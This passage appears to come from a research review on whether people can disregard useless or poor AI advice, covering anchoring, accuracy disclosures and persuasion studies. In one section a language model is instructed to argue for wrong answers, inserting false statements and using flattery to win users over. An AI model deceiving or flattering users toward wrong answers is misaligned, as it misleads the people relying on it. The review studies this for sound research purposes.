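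This failure is more surprising in a judge-adviser experiment than in the wheel experiment. People who saw the wheel had no record of what they would otherwise have said. In a judge-adviser experiment, people have just given a first estimate and could eliminate the advice's influence by repeating that estimate. Someone who instead moves from 40 to 42 after seeing a random 60 must have come to think, for some reason, that 42 is a better answer.

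Schultze gives two reasons, which match the inference and selective-recall explanations. People misjudged the validity of the numbers and treated them as possibly informative. They also tested whether the advice could be right, which brought to mind knowledge that supported it. A more convincing demonstration that the numbers are random should reduce the misjudgement but would not affect the recalled facts.

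In *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017) report four experiments in which participants systematically moved their estimates towards advice that the experimenters had introduced as useless. This could have been deliberate, since someone may reason that a small adjustment does no harm. The researchers therefore controlled for participants' intended use of the advice, and the shift remained. They interpret the remaining shift as anchoring and report that its size did not depend on the quality of the advice.

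The argument depends mostly on separating the influence people meant the advice to have from any influence beyond that. If people report how much weight they meant to give the advice, a researcher can relate their shifts to these reports and calculate the expected shift for someone who meant to give it none.

That calculation is reliable only if the statements are accurate. Participants who have just heard that the advice is useless may be embarrassed to admit that they used it, and any use they conceal will be counted as residual pull. Honest but imprecise answers cause a similar error. Suppose people intend weights that average 0.1 and carry them out exactly, with no residual pull, but half of the variation in what they report is noise. The fitted line relating shifts to reported intentions will be half as steep as it should be, and will predict a weight of 0.05 for someone who reported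 intending none, which would be mistaken for residual pull.

People who simply reconsider an estimate can also appear to be following a random number. Suppose first estimates of a jar of 50 coins scatter around 50, with a typical error of 10. When people reconsider, those who said 65 tend to come down and those who said 35 tend to go up. Most random numbers between 0 and 100 are below 65, and most are above 35, so both groups will usually seem to have moved towards the numbers. If reconsidering removes half of each person's error on average, relating shifts to the gap between first estimate and number gives a weight of about 0.05, even though the numbers had no influence. Researchers can avoid this by comparing people who saw high numbers with people who saw low ones, as with the wheel, or by using the regression that Rebholz and colleagues recommend, which accounts for the first estimate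 separately.

Both errors are too small to produce a weight of 0.3, but they would be hard to distinguish from a residual pull of 0.05. The claim that people cannot ignore useless advice is therefore better supported when the pull is larger. The wheel experiment is the clearest evidence that the pull can be large, because it compares groups and so rules out second thoughts as an explanation.

### The prediction of a floor

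If residual pull does not depend on the quality of the advice, a lower opinion of the adviser reduces only intended use. Telling people that an AI is inaccurate should then lower the weight they give its advice, and telling them that it is very inaccurate should lower it further. But no statement about accuracy should remove the residual pull, so the weight should stay above zero.

This prediction reconciles two findings that seem to conflict. In the large anchoring experiment, less diagnostic numbers had less effect, while Schultze and colleagues found that anchoring did not depend on quality. Both can be right because the first result concerns the whole shift in people's estimates and the second only the part they did not intend. An effect of exactly zero for random numbers would refute the prediction. The meta-analysis reported a "reduced (or null)" effect, which is compatible with either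 a small minimum effect or none.

The weight people give to advice from other people falls less steeply as the adviser gets worse, a pattern that resembles a floor. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 346 results and found that only the apparent quality of the adviser predicted the weight independently of other factors. The weight fell by 0.11 between good and neutral advisers and by 0.05 between neutral and poor ones, reaching 0.32 for poor advisers. Much of that 0.32 may be intended and sensible, so it is not itself the floor. The three labels also do not mark equal steps in quality, so the smaller second drop may mean only that people saw less difference between a neutral adviser and a poor one.

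To measure the floor, an experiment must offer advice at several levels of quality, including advice that participants accept as useless, and record how they intended to use it. If the prediction is right, the total weight should fall with quality while the residual part stays constant. If the floor comes from lingering doubt that the advice is useless, the residual part should shrink as the demonstration of its uselessness becomes more convincing. Experiments that tell users how accurate an AI is can supply several of these levels, but few include an AI with no accuracy.

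A low floor would add little error to any one judgement. In the earlier example, a person estimates 40 coins, typically misses by 10, and sees a random number between 0 and 100. A residual pull of 0.05 raises their typical error from 10 coins to about 10.1, and a pull of 0.1 raises it to about 10.5. The harm is greater when many people see the same number. If a broken AI shows 100 coins for every jar, a pull of 0.1 moves everyone who starts at 40 up to 46, and averaging their answers does not remove the 6 extra coins. If each person saw a different random number, the effects would mostly cancel out.

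### Arbitrary numbers and genuine advice

The random-number experiments don't show whether people treat a useless estimate of the jar in front of them like a random number or like advice. In *Advice taking under uncertainty*, Hütter and Fiedler (2019) report four experiments in which they presented the same information either as advice or as an arbitrary anchor. People gave the arbitrary anchors less weight than the advice, but the anchors still systematically affected their final judgements.

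Hütter and Fiedler also looked at confidence, which offers a way to judge people's intentions without asking about them. How far people moved towards a number was related to how confident they felt when the number was advice, but not when it was an arbitrary anchor. Hütter and Fiedler take this as a sign that people did not consider the anchor informative, since someone who thinks they have learned something should become more sure of the answer. This supports the idea of residual pull, but only indirectly, because people can use a number they half believe without feeling more confident.

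The results are consistent with any number having some minimum influence on people's estimates, and with deliberate use of advice adding to it. But one result complicates Schultze and colleagues' claim that quality makes no difference to anchoring. Hütter and Fiedler found that a number's influence depended on its "aboutness", meaning whether it referred to the question people were answering. A random number may have no aboutness, while a broken AI's estimate of the coins in a jar is still about those coins. People may find such an estimate harder to dismiss, even if they know it is no more informative than a random number. If so, experiments with random numbers underestimate the influence of useless AI advice.

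It made no difference in these experiments whether the number supposedly came from a person or a computer. This counts against the idea that people give useless numbers some weight out of politeness, since nobody has to be polite to a computer. In the photograph and song experiments of Logg and colleagues, by contrast, labelling the advice as an algorithm's raised its weight by more than a tenth. Those participants had good advice and could reasonably think that an algorithm was better at the task. If a label works by changing how much people intend to use advice, it should have little effect when the number is arbitrary.

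### High and low values labelled as AI

*Trusting the AI rather than the expert?* (Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested anchoring with numbers that people believed came from an AI. Before the 2024 Olympic Games, 273 people in Germany, many of them active in the sports concerned, estimated a team's chance of winning its match in men's football, handball or field hockey. For each match, they saw either no further information or a probability attributed to an expert or to an AI. The final analysis covered 70 matches.

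Neither source existed. Wunderlich and colleagues calculated a realistic probability for each match from betting odds on who would win the tournament, then raised or lowered it. Participants saw the higher or lower version at random, and the two differed by about 15 percentage points on average. They gave no estimate before seeing the number, so the comparison, as with the wheel, is between estimates made after the higher and lower numbers.

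Seeing the higher value rather than the lower one raised estimates by 4.75 points, or about 0.32 of the gap between the two values. The shift was 1.32 points larger for the AI than for the expert, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a slightly larger shift for the expert to a shift about 3 points larger for the AI. Participants were also slightly more confident in their estimates when the number was labeled as coming from the AI, by about 0.1 on a six-point scale.

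At the end, Wunderlich and colleagues asked which of the two sources had been most helpful. About half of the participants said that neither had, although their estimates had still shifted.

| Source called most helpful | Share of participants | Difference between high and low values | As a share of the 15-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 17% | 8.64 points | 0.58 |
| Expert | 29% | 5.88 points | 0.39 |
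| Neither | 51% | 2.70 points | 0.18 |

Wunderlich and colleagues see a gap between how relevant participants thought the numbers were and how much they relied on them. They suggest that participants may have assumed afterwards that they would have given the same estimates without help. Participants judged the numbers' relevance after making all their estimates, so their answers may describe how the experience felt in retrospect rather than what they believed while using the numbers. Those whose estimates moved less toward the numbers also had more reason to say that nothing had helped. The subgroup analysis was exploratory, and Wunderlich and colleagues did not test whether the groups differed from one another.

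The 0.18 in the last row doesn't measure the floor, because the values were useful and nobody told participants otherwise. On average, the values were only about 7 or 8 points from a realistic probability, while participants' estimates for the same match typically varied by about 16 points. If these figures are treated as rough error sizes, the benchmark weight is well above 0.5, so most participants, including many who found the values unhelpful, would probably have done better to follow them more closely. A test of residual pull in this setting would need to show the same high and low values at random, convince participants that the values had nothing to do with the teams, and check whether the two groups' estimates still differed.

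## Experiments that tell users how accurate the AI is

People may follow poor AI advice because they overestimate the AI's accuracy. If that is the only reason, telling them how often the AI is right should stop them from following poor advice. If advice also influences people who know it is unreliable, this information should reduce its influence but not eliminate it. Researchers can test this by giving two groups the same advice and telling only one group how accurate the AI is.

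### A lie detector that is right one time in five

The best evidence that disclosure works comes from *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024). The study used transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, an American television show from the 1950s in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Each of 545 participants read five transcripts and guessed which contestant was genuine, so a random guess had a 33% chance of being right. Participants then saw an AI's guess for each transcript and chose between that and their own, knowing that a correct final answer could earn them $3.

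The AI was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, which had picked the right contestant in 56% of 132 transcripts. By choosing which transcripts to show, the researchers created three advisers that were right on one, two or three of the five. Half of the participants learned only that an AI had read the same transcripts and made guesses. The other half also learned its score. Those with the worst adviser read that it had "correctly identified the real John or Jane Doe in one of the five sets" and that its accuracy was 20%.

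| AI's accuracy | Disclosed? | First guesses right | Switched to the AI's guess | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 30.1% | 21.5% | 25.5% |
| 20% | Yes | 25.5% | 13.6% | 25.1% |
| 40% | No | 39.8% | 24.3% | 37.5% |
| 40% | Yes | 41.8% | 17.1% | 44.0% |
| 60% | No | 37.4% | 24.9% | 47.9% |
| 60% | Yes | 36.2% | 22.9% | 46.2% |

Participants who were not told how accurate their adviser was switched answers about equally often whichever adviser they had. They could not tell the three advisers apart. When asked at the end how many of their adviser's five guesses had been right, they gave averages between 2.7 and 2.9 for all three. Switching lowered the accuracy of those with the worst adviser by 4.6 percentage points, so they would have done better to ignore its advice. Participants who were told that this adviser was right only 20% of the time switched about a third less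 often, and their accuracy barely changed.

Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that people rely too much on a poor AI because they expect too much of it, and that they adjust once they learn how accurate it is. This also explains why disclosure had little effect with the best adviser, whose 60% accuracy was close to what participants already expected.

### How much of the recovery came from the disclosure

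The two groups with the worst adviser ended up almost equally accurate, at 25.5% and 25.1% (p = 0.88). The informed group seems to have recovered only because its first guesses were worse, and participants made those guesses before they heard of any AI. The disclosure was randomly assigned, so the gap in first guesses was probably luck. The groups did differ when each was compared with its own first guesses, which adjusts for that gap (p = 0.03). But a group that starts with more right answers can also lose more of them by switching.

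Each group gave 455 answers. The uninformed group switched 98 times, for a net loss of 21 right answers. The informed group switched 62 times, for a net loss of 2. The paper reports the informed group's change as a gain of 0.4 percentage points, but its accuracy rates show a loss of that size. If the informed group's switches had been as harmful as the uninformed group's, it would have lost about 13 right answers. Switching less often therefore accounts for about 8 of the 19 answers' difference between the groups' losses. The other 11 came from switches that did less harm, either because informed participants chose more carefully when to switch or because they had fewer right answers to give up.

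The drop in switching is more certain than the benefit to accuracy. The accuracy test treats each person's five answers as separate observations, which can make a result look more reliable than it is. For switching, Bhattacharya and colleagues also ran an analysis that grouped answers by person and accounted for participants' confidence and how hard they found each transcript, and the drop was still about 9 points (p = 0.005).

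The remaining 62 switches might be due to a residual pull toward the AI's choice. On average, they were a mistake given what participants knew. If the AI's choice has a 20% chance of being right, the other two contestants have 40% each, so even someone guessing blindly should keep a guess that differs from the AI's. Participants also gave their own guesses an average 62% chance of being right.

But the disclosure said that exactly one of these five guesses was right, which gave people a reason to look for it. On average, they switched to the AI's answer on about 0.7 of their five transcripts. Someone who switches only on the transcript that baffled them most is using the advice deliberately, and perhaps sensibly. Participants did switch more often when they were unsure or found the transcript difficult. They also could not choose the third contestant, so anyone who doubted their own guess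 could change it only to the AI's answer.

The AI's score of 20% was below chance, so its guesses were good evidence against the contestants it picked. A stated accuracy of 33% would have been a better test of whether advice still influences people who know it is uninformative, because the guesses would have carried no information, like the random numbers in earlier experiments.

### Warnings without an accuracy rate

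Users often get a caution that does not say how accurate the system is. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, for example, requires a written advisory to accompany scores from COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will commit another crime. An online experiment with 225 participants tested part of the advisory's recommended wording. Participants read descriptions of 40 real defendants from Florida and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. One group saw only the defendant's details and criminal record, and a second also saw the COMPAS score. A third saw all of this and a statement that some studies had questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high-risk.

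The first group was right 54.2% of the time, the second 51.0% and the third 53.5%. The second group did not differ significantly from either of the others (p = 0.15 in both comparisons). COMPAS was right 65.0% of the time, so participants could have raised their accuracy by following it.

This is weak evidence that disclaimers fail. Seeing the scores had not measurably changed accuracy, so there was no clear effect for the disclaimer to undo. People might also have relied less on the scores without their accuracy changing, if they ignored good and bad predictions alike. And the disclaimer was about unfairness to minorities. It gave people no reason to discount a white defendant's score and didn't indicate how much to discount anyone else's.

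The same researchers then measured how strongly the scores influenced people. They lowered each COMPAS score by three points for one group and raised it by three for another, keeping scores between 0 and 10, and asked participants to rate each defendant's risk. The ratings averaged 3.88 with the lowered scores and 5.96 with the raised ones. The two versions of a score differed by at most six points, so the difference in average ratings was at least 0.35 times the difference in scores. The researchers' own figure for this ratio, averaged over the defendants, is 0.57.

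The altered scores clearly influenced people, but participants had no reason to suspect the alteration. Giving weight to a score from a program used in real courts is sensible if nothing suggests that it is wrong. The second experiment also had no group that read the disclaimer. Combining the two designs would have been more informative, because a disclaimer that works should shrink the gap between 3.88 and 5.96 among people who read it.

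### A robot that says it is fallible

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), a robot adviser told participants that it could process images but was fallible, and stressed that the decisions were theirs. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. The robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random and agreed with the participant half the time, but participants did not know this.

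In a laboratory experiment with 135 people, participants changed their answer in 58.3% of cases when the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed. In an online experiment with 423 people, participants changed their answer in 67.3% of cases when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. Participants did not learn during the task whether their answers were right.

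People followed the useless advice, but they had not recognised it as useless. In the online experiment, participants rated how well the robot could do the task from 1 (terrible) to 5 (perfect). They gave it 3.78 on average and themselves 2.85. The robot's statement that it was fallible had evidently not given them a low opinion of it, and it needn't have, since a system that is right 99% of the time is also fallible.

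Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have inferred that the robot was faulty from how often it disagreed with them. But participants had little chance to do so in twelve trials. The random robot disagreed on six, and a robot as accurate as the laboratory participants would have disagreed on about five if its errors were independent of theirs.

All participants heard the robot's warning, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have changed their answers even more often without it. The large loss of accuracy shows how much harm useless advice can do when people trust it, but it is weak evidence about the effect of advice they know to be useless.

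People may also read more certainty into a machine's advice than it has expressed. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) had participants watch a person or an AI make choices, such as which of two noisy images contained a pattern, and rate how confident each seemed. Participants rated the AI as more confident even when its behaviour was identical to the person's. Changing participants' beliefs about the agents' ability also changed how confident the agents seemed. Telling users an AI's accuracy rate might therefore weaken the influence of its advice both by giving them a reason to discount it and by making the AI seem less confident. A general statement that the system can err may not have either effect.

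### Telling doctors that an algorithm is good

Pálfi and colleagues instead gave half of their doctors favourable information about the cancer risk calculator. These doctors read that researchers had derived it from the records of 2.5 million British patients and that it performed "very well" in a separate validation study. They could reread the description during the practice cases and saw it again before the second of two sessions.

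After seeing the calculator's figure, the doctors moved their own estimates towards it by 10.2 percentage points on average. Those who had read the description moved 0.37 points further than the others (95% confidence interval −1.17 to 1.90), which rules out a large effect but not a small one. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit an effect and no effect, barely reached the conventional threshold for favouring no effect. In a simpler analysis that Pálfi and colleagues had not planned in advance, the difference was 1.42 points, with weak evidence for an effect.

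The kind of accuracy they reported may have been part of the reason. The 90% in the description measured how often the calculator gave higher risks to patients with cancer than to those without it. If the calculator doubled every patient's risk, it would still rank patients the same way and score 90%, but its estimates would be badly wrong. A doctor deciding whether to change an estimate from 10% to 20% needs to know how close the calculator's figures usually come to the true risk.

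The doctors also gave the advice a high weight to begin with, and telling people that something they already rely on is accurate may change little. The same thing happened with the best adviser in the lie-detection experiment. Neither result shows how these people would respond if they were told the advice was poor. To find out, researchers would have to tell doctors that a calculator predicts poorly and see whether the doctors' estimates still move towards its figures.

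### An algorithm that imitates criminals

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022), in *Zombies in the Loop?*, gave people a reason to distrust an algorithm without mentioning its accuracy. Participants imagined choosing between a friend and a stranger in one of three situations. In one, a recruiter felt obliged to a friend but thought another applicant was more suitable. An adviser told participants that favouring the friend either was or was not ethically acceptable, and they rated from 0 to 100 how inclined they were to choose the stranger.

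In the first of three studies, participants read that the algorithm imitated the judgements of impartial human advisers. Those who received its advice that favouring a friend was acceptable gave ratings 12.75 points lower than those who received the opposite advice. Advice from an impartial person made a difference of 16.03 points, which was not statistically significantly different from the algorithm's effect. In the second study, participants followed the algorithm's advice even though they had read that its basis was unknown.

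The third study comes closest to testing whether people can disregard a source they distrust. Some participants received advice from a convicted criminal, and others from an algorithm that imitated convicted criminals. The criminal's advice had no detectable influence, which suggests that people did not regard criminals as good moral advisers, but the algorithm's advice still influenced the participants who received it.

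Krügel and colleagues interpret this as overtrust in AI. The comparison is useful because it shows that the description was bad enough to make people disregard a human adviser, but it doesn't show that they thought equally badly of the algorithm. They may have assumed that a machine built from many criminals' judgements would filter out the worst of them, or that anything called an algorithm must be competent. Nobody can calculate a benchmark weight here either, because the dilemmas have no agreed right answers to measure errors against.

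People may also use moral advice for something other than finding the right answer. In a follow-up published in 2026, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl found that giving reasons did not make people accept advice more readily, whether it came from a chatbot or a moral adviser. They suggest that advice offers people an easy way out of a dilemma. For example, a recruiter who wants to hire a friend may welcome an algorithm's recommendation to do so without thinking it is a good one. The remaining influence is not residual pull in this case, because the recruiter intends to use the advice.

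### How far the disclosures worked

The five tasks differ in what participants learned about the AI and in whether anyone received the same advice without that information.

| Task | Answer | Information about the AI | Group without it | Effect of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting a liar | One of three people | Exact accuracy | Yes | Less switching to a poor adviser |
| Predicting reoffending | Yes or no | Possible bias against minorities | Yes | No significant change in accuracy |
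| Estimating cancer risk | Number | Favourable description | Yes | No clear change in revisions |
| Identifying a threat | Enemy or civilian | "Fallible" | No | Unknown |
| Moral dilemma | Rating from 0 to 100 | Imitates criminals | No, but a human criminal for comparison | Advice still had influence |

Of the disclosures covered here, only an exact accuracy rate clearly reduced reliance on poor advice. This fits the reasoning behind the benchmark weight, because people need to compare the AI's errors with their own, and a word like "fallible" doesn't tell them enough to do that. But no experiment gave some people an exact rate and others a vague warning on the same task, so the difference could come from the tasks. People who had to remember briefly shown images were unsure of their answers, while people who read a transcript could review the evidence themselves.

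Only the lie-detection experiment supports full recovery, and only in the sense that informed participants' final answers were about as accurate as their first guesses. Two results could suggest that some influence always remains: informed participants in that experiment still sometimes switched their answers, and the algorithm that imitated criminals still influenced people. But in both cases people could have had reasons to use the advice, so neither result isolates influence that they were unable to disregard. The experiments on COMPAS, cancer and drones cannot settle the question because none of them both told people that the advice was inaccurate and measured its remaining influence.

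Inattention could also make it seem that people can't fully disregard useless advice. Krügel and colleagues discarded about a fifth of their participants for failing a comprehension question, and Colombatto and Fleming excluded 17 people from one experiment for failing questions about how accurate the agents were. Suppose people give an AI's advice a weight of 0.4 until they learn that it is useless, and one person in five misses the message. Even if everyone else ignores the advice completely, the average weight will still be 0.08. Researchers would be looking for a remaining influence of about that size, so they need to check who took in the disclosure. Inattention is a less likely explanation for the lie-detection result. The informed group still switched 63% as often as the uninformed one, so well over half of the informed group would have had to miss a short message about the AI's score.

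None of these experiments gave people a numerical estimate from an AI and told them that its estimates were poor. Counting how often people switch answers can miss a small influence, because people can lose confidence without switching. In the drone experiments, participants who kept their answer after the robot disagreed lost 9.5 points of confidence on a 100-point scale in the laboratory and 8.4 online. Their doubts were understandable because they believed that the robot was competent. But advice that people know to be poor could also lower their confidence, by a smaller amount, without changing anyone's answer.

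## Experiments in which users must discover that the AI is wrong

People who ask an AI for advice seldom see its accuracy rate for the kind of question they are asking. They have to judge the advice by reading it or by finding out how earlier advice turned out. An experiment that leaves this judgment to participants mostly tests whether they can detect bad advice. Someone who follows a wrong answer because it looked right might have disregarded it if they had known it was wrong. But some participants do discover that the advice is poor, and their behavior afterward is better evidence of whether people can disregard advice they know to be poor.

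### Conversations with an adviser that keeps being wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports four experiments that compare people who found out that their adviser was wrong with people who didn't. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct.

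The model argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often participants switched to its answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. In part of the third experiment, the model gave only its answer, without any conversation.

| Experiment | Correct answers shown? | Switched to an adviser that had always been right | Half right | Always wrong |
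|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, answer only | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, answer only | No | 19% | – | 16% |

The rates are much higher in the first two experiments because the fifth conversation was about a question the participant was very unsure about. The adviser was right half the time. In the third experiment, the researchers chose the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser was always wrong.

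Participants who saw the correct answers relied much less on an adviser that had been wrong. Those who didn't see them followed a model that had been wrong four times in a row about as often as one that had been right four times. In the third experiment, participants without feedback followed the model that had been wrong more often (48% vs. 38%), but chance could easily produce that difference (p = 0.35). This experiment is the best evidence that feedback matters because it assigned feedback at random, while the first two experiments ran at different times.

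The design made it unusually hard to detect a bad adviser without feedback. Participants had confidently given wrong answers to half of the questions in the first four conversations, and the adviser agreed with them on exactly half of the questions. Someone who knows a subject well would normally notice that a model that is always wrong keeps contradicting them, but in this experiment it contradicted participants no more often than a perfect model did.

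The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and all participants saw the correct answers. In the first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the participants who disagreed with it, compared with 50% for the human advisers. GPT-5's persuasion rate rose only to 90% after four correct answers in a row, but fell to 55% after two errors in four answers. People seem to trust a language model at first and to trust it less only after they see evidence of its errors.

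### What four errors should teach

Participants who still followed the adviser after four errors may not simply have been unable to disregard advice they knew to be bad. When there are only two options, an adviser known to be always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, since the option it doesn't recommend must be correct. When such an adviser disagrees with someone, that person should become more confident in their own answer.

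In the first experiment, participants' average confidence in their answer to the fifth question was 21% on a scale where 0% was a pure guess, equivalent to about a 60% chance of being right. If someone with no prior opinion of the adviser has seen it fail four times out of four, a standard rule for learning from such records puts the chance that its next answer is right at one in six. Its disagreement should then raise the person's estimate of their own chance of being right from 60% to about 88%, so they should not switch.

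Most people already have some opinion of AI. Someone might trust it as much as if they had seen it answer nine out of ten questions correctly. If it then got four more questions wrong, its record would be nine right out of fourteen, and they would give its next answer a 64% chance of being right. That is still better than their own 60%, so they should switch to its answer. Four errors are therefore much weaker evidence to an experienced user of a good chatbot than to someone without expectations.

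Participants' ratings suggest that most had lost more trust than that. Those whose adviser had always been wrong later rated their likelihood of following it in a real situation at an average of 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the frequency of its errors at 5.6 out of 7. Yet 61% of them had switched to its answer, well above the 40% that the researchers assumed would switch if people simply reconsidered a question they were so unsure about. The experiment didn't test that assumption with a group that reconsidered its answers without an adviser.

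The gap between the ratings and the switching is suggestive, but both are group averages, so the participants who gave the lowest ratings may have been the ones who did not switch. Participants also gave their ratings after the fifth conversation, when they had learned whether the adviser was right that time too.

The adviser that was right half of the time is closer to the useless advice of the earlier experiments, because a coin toss does equally well with two options. In the fourth experiment, 55% of participants switched to such a model's answer on questions where their initial confidence averaged about 90%. However, they rated its reliability at 4.0 out of 7, so they had not recognised it as useless, and they had little reason to after seeing only two errors in four conversations.

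### Arguments and bare answers

The model also gave explanations, calculations and replies to objections, which can change someone's mind in ways that a number alone cannot. A person who distrusts a source may still reasonably accept a proof from it if they can follow each step. When the model argued for a wrong answer, its messages contained false statements in 94% of conversations, but participants who could not spot them had to rely on the argument. Those who switched may have been persuaded by that argument rather than anchored by seeing an answer.

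In one part of the third experiment, participants had no conversation with the AI and saw only a line naming one answer as correct. Averaged over all conditions, 17% switched to that answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Among participants who had learned that the adviser was always wrong, 6%, or about three people, switched after seeing only the line. The researchers expected about 3% by chance, and the difference was not statistically significant. With a conversation, 21% switched, which also fell short of significance (p = 0.07).

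This is the most encouraging result for the view that people can ignore an AI they have found to be bad. But participants started out about 95% confident on these questions, so the result can't show how a bare answer affects someone who is unsure. Their confidence also moved 9 points towards the bare answer on a 100-point scale, although disagreement from an adviser that is always wrong should have made them more sure. Some of this shift may be unrelated to the adviser, since people who start near certainty have little room to become more confident.

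Of the model's tactics, flattery was most clearly associated with success, even when the researchers looked only at the model's opening message. They did not assign flattery at random, so the model may have used it partly in response to people who already seemed inclined to agree. If flattery does persuade people, a chatbot that gives bad advice could keep influencing them where a faulty calculator would not.

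### Spotting a bad answer by looking at it

People can sometimes tell that advice is wrong without feedback, because they know something about the question. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, participants answered questions they felt confident about. Among those who disagreed with the model and never saw the correct answers, it persuaded 81% when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. But they did not carry their doubts over to the fifth conversation. The researchers suggest that participants felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the model was unreliable.

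Users can notice that numerical advice is wrong when it is far too high. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) asked participants how many people were in a photograph and then showed them advice. In their third experiment, the advice was exactly right for half of the photographs and double the true number for the rest. Some participants read that the advice came from an algorithm trained on 5,000 images, and others read that it was the average guess of 5,000 people.

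The weight on advice was about 0.11 lower for the doubled figures when they supposedly came from the crowd and about 0.14 lower when they supposedly came from the algorithm, so people penalised the algorithm slightly more for the same mistake. Both reductions are small for advice that wrong. Someone who correctly estimates 100 people, sees 200, and cuts their weight on the advice from 0.4 to 0.26 would still end up at 126.

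Even that reduction may not mean that people recognised the doubled figures as wrong, because advice far from a first estimate tends to get less weight whatever its quality. To separate the effect of distance from the effect of recognising errors, researchers would need to test accurate advice that was equally far from people's estimates.

A later experiment seems to show that people handle bad advice worse when it comes from an algorithm. In *Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task*, Bogert, Lauharatanahirun and Schecter (2022) gave 154 participants 18 word puzzles each, with good advice on half and poor advice on the rest. Participants changed 31% of their answers when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 18% when it was labelled as coming from other people. Their final answers were right 66.5% and 79.7% of the time, respectively.

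The difference in accuracy was already present in the first guesses, which participants made before seeing advice on each puzzle. Calculating back from the paper's counts of changed answers gives about 59% correct first guesses for the algorithm group and about 73% for the crowd group. Advice then raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points in both groups. The algorithm group also had more wrong guesses to correct, which explains much of its extra switching. It is unclear why its first guesses were worse. The groups may have differed by chance, or people who expected an algorithm's help may have tried less hard.

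### Pay for accuracy

None of the conversation experiments paid people for right answers, so participants may not have cared enough to check the adviser's claims. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested the effect of pay in five experiments with 3,132 participants, who answered six questions about details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, and the model that gave the advice, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question.

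In the first four experiments, participants with access to the AI chose whether to ask it, but in the last, its answer appeared automatically. Some participants in that last experiment earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for saying they didn't know. Every question came with a reminder of these terms.

| Last experiment of Marcoccia and colleagues | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
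|---|---|---|---|
| No pay, no AI | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| No pay, AI answer shown | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| Pay, no AI | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| Pay, AI answer shown | 7% | 14% | 79% |

Participants almost never said "I don't know" when they saw the AI's answers. Across the experiments without pay, they were also right less often, 9.2% of the time with the AI compared with 27.5% without it. Some people must therefore have given up correct answers that they knew or would have guessed.

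Pay doubled the share of right answers among people who saw the AI's advice but did not change it among people who had no AI, so it probably made people more willing to override the AI rather than better at remembering the films. In the two experiments that combined pay with a choice of whether to ask, paid participants also asked less often (4.5 times instead of 5.3 in one of them). They had learned nothing new about the AI's quality, which suggests that without pay, some people had doubts or ideas of their own but didn't bother to act on them. Pay had little or no effect on anchoring in the large experiment with supplied numbers described earlier. The two results are compatible if pay changes how much people choose to use advice but does little to reduce influence they don't intend.

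Even when paid, people who saw the AI's answers got about half as many questions right as people who didn't. The shares in the table imply that people lost an average of about 39 cents with the AI and 4 cents without it. They would have lost nothing by declining all six questions.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But participants did not know that. Nobody told them the advice was bad or showed them the correct answers as they went along. Under the payment rule, someone gains on average by answering whenever they are more than 50% sure. In the experiment that measured confidence, paid participants with access to the AI averaged 73.5 out of 100, so answering was reasonable given what they believed. Average confidence without the AI was 37.7, so those participants should have declined more often than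 the 21% of the time they did.

Participants were wrong to be so confident. Without pay, their confidence averaged 29.6 when they had no AI and 75.9 when they could ask it. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer may lower the threshold at which people feel they know enough to reply. Participants may also have assumed that an AI would know about films. Several leading models that the researchers tried were frequently correct on all but the hardest question. The experiments are good evidence that people fail to detect confident errors on topics they know little about, but they can't show whether people who had detected the errors would still have shifted their answers towards them.

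Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call the uncritical adoption of an AI's output "cognitive surrender", which is close to automation bias. Their three experiments with 1,372 people used an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions tempt people into a quick wrong answer. The researchers secretly varied whether the AI's answers were right. Faulty answers lowered participants' accuracy under time pressure and also when they received pay and feedback, which are therefore not a complete remedy. But even people who use an AI ideally lose some accuracy on questions it gets wrong, so the loss alone is not enough to distinguish surrender from sensible reliance.

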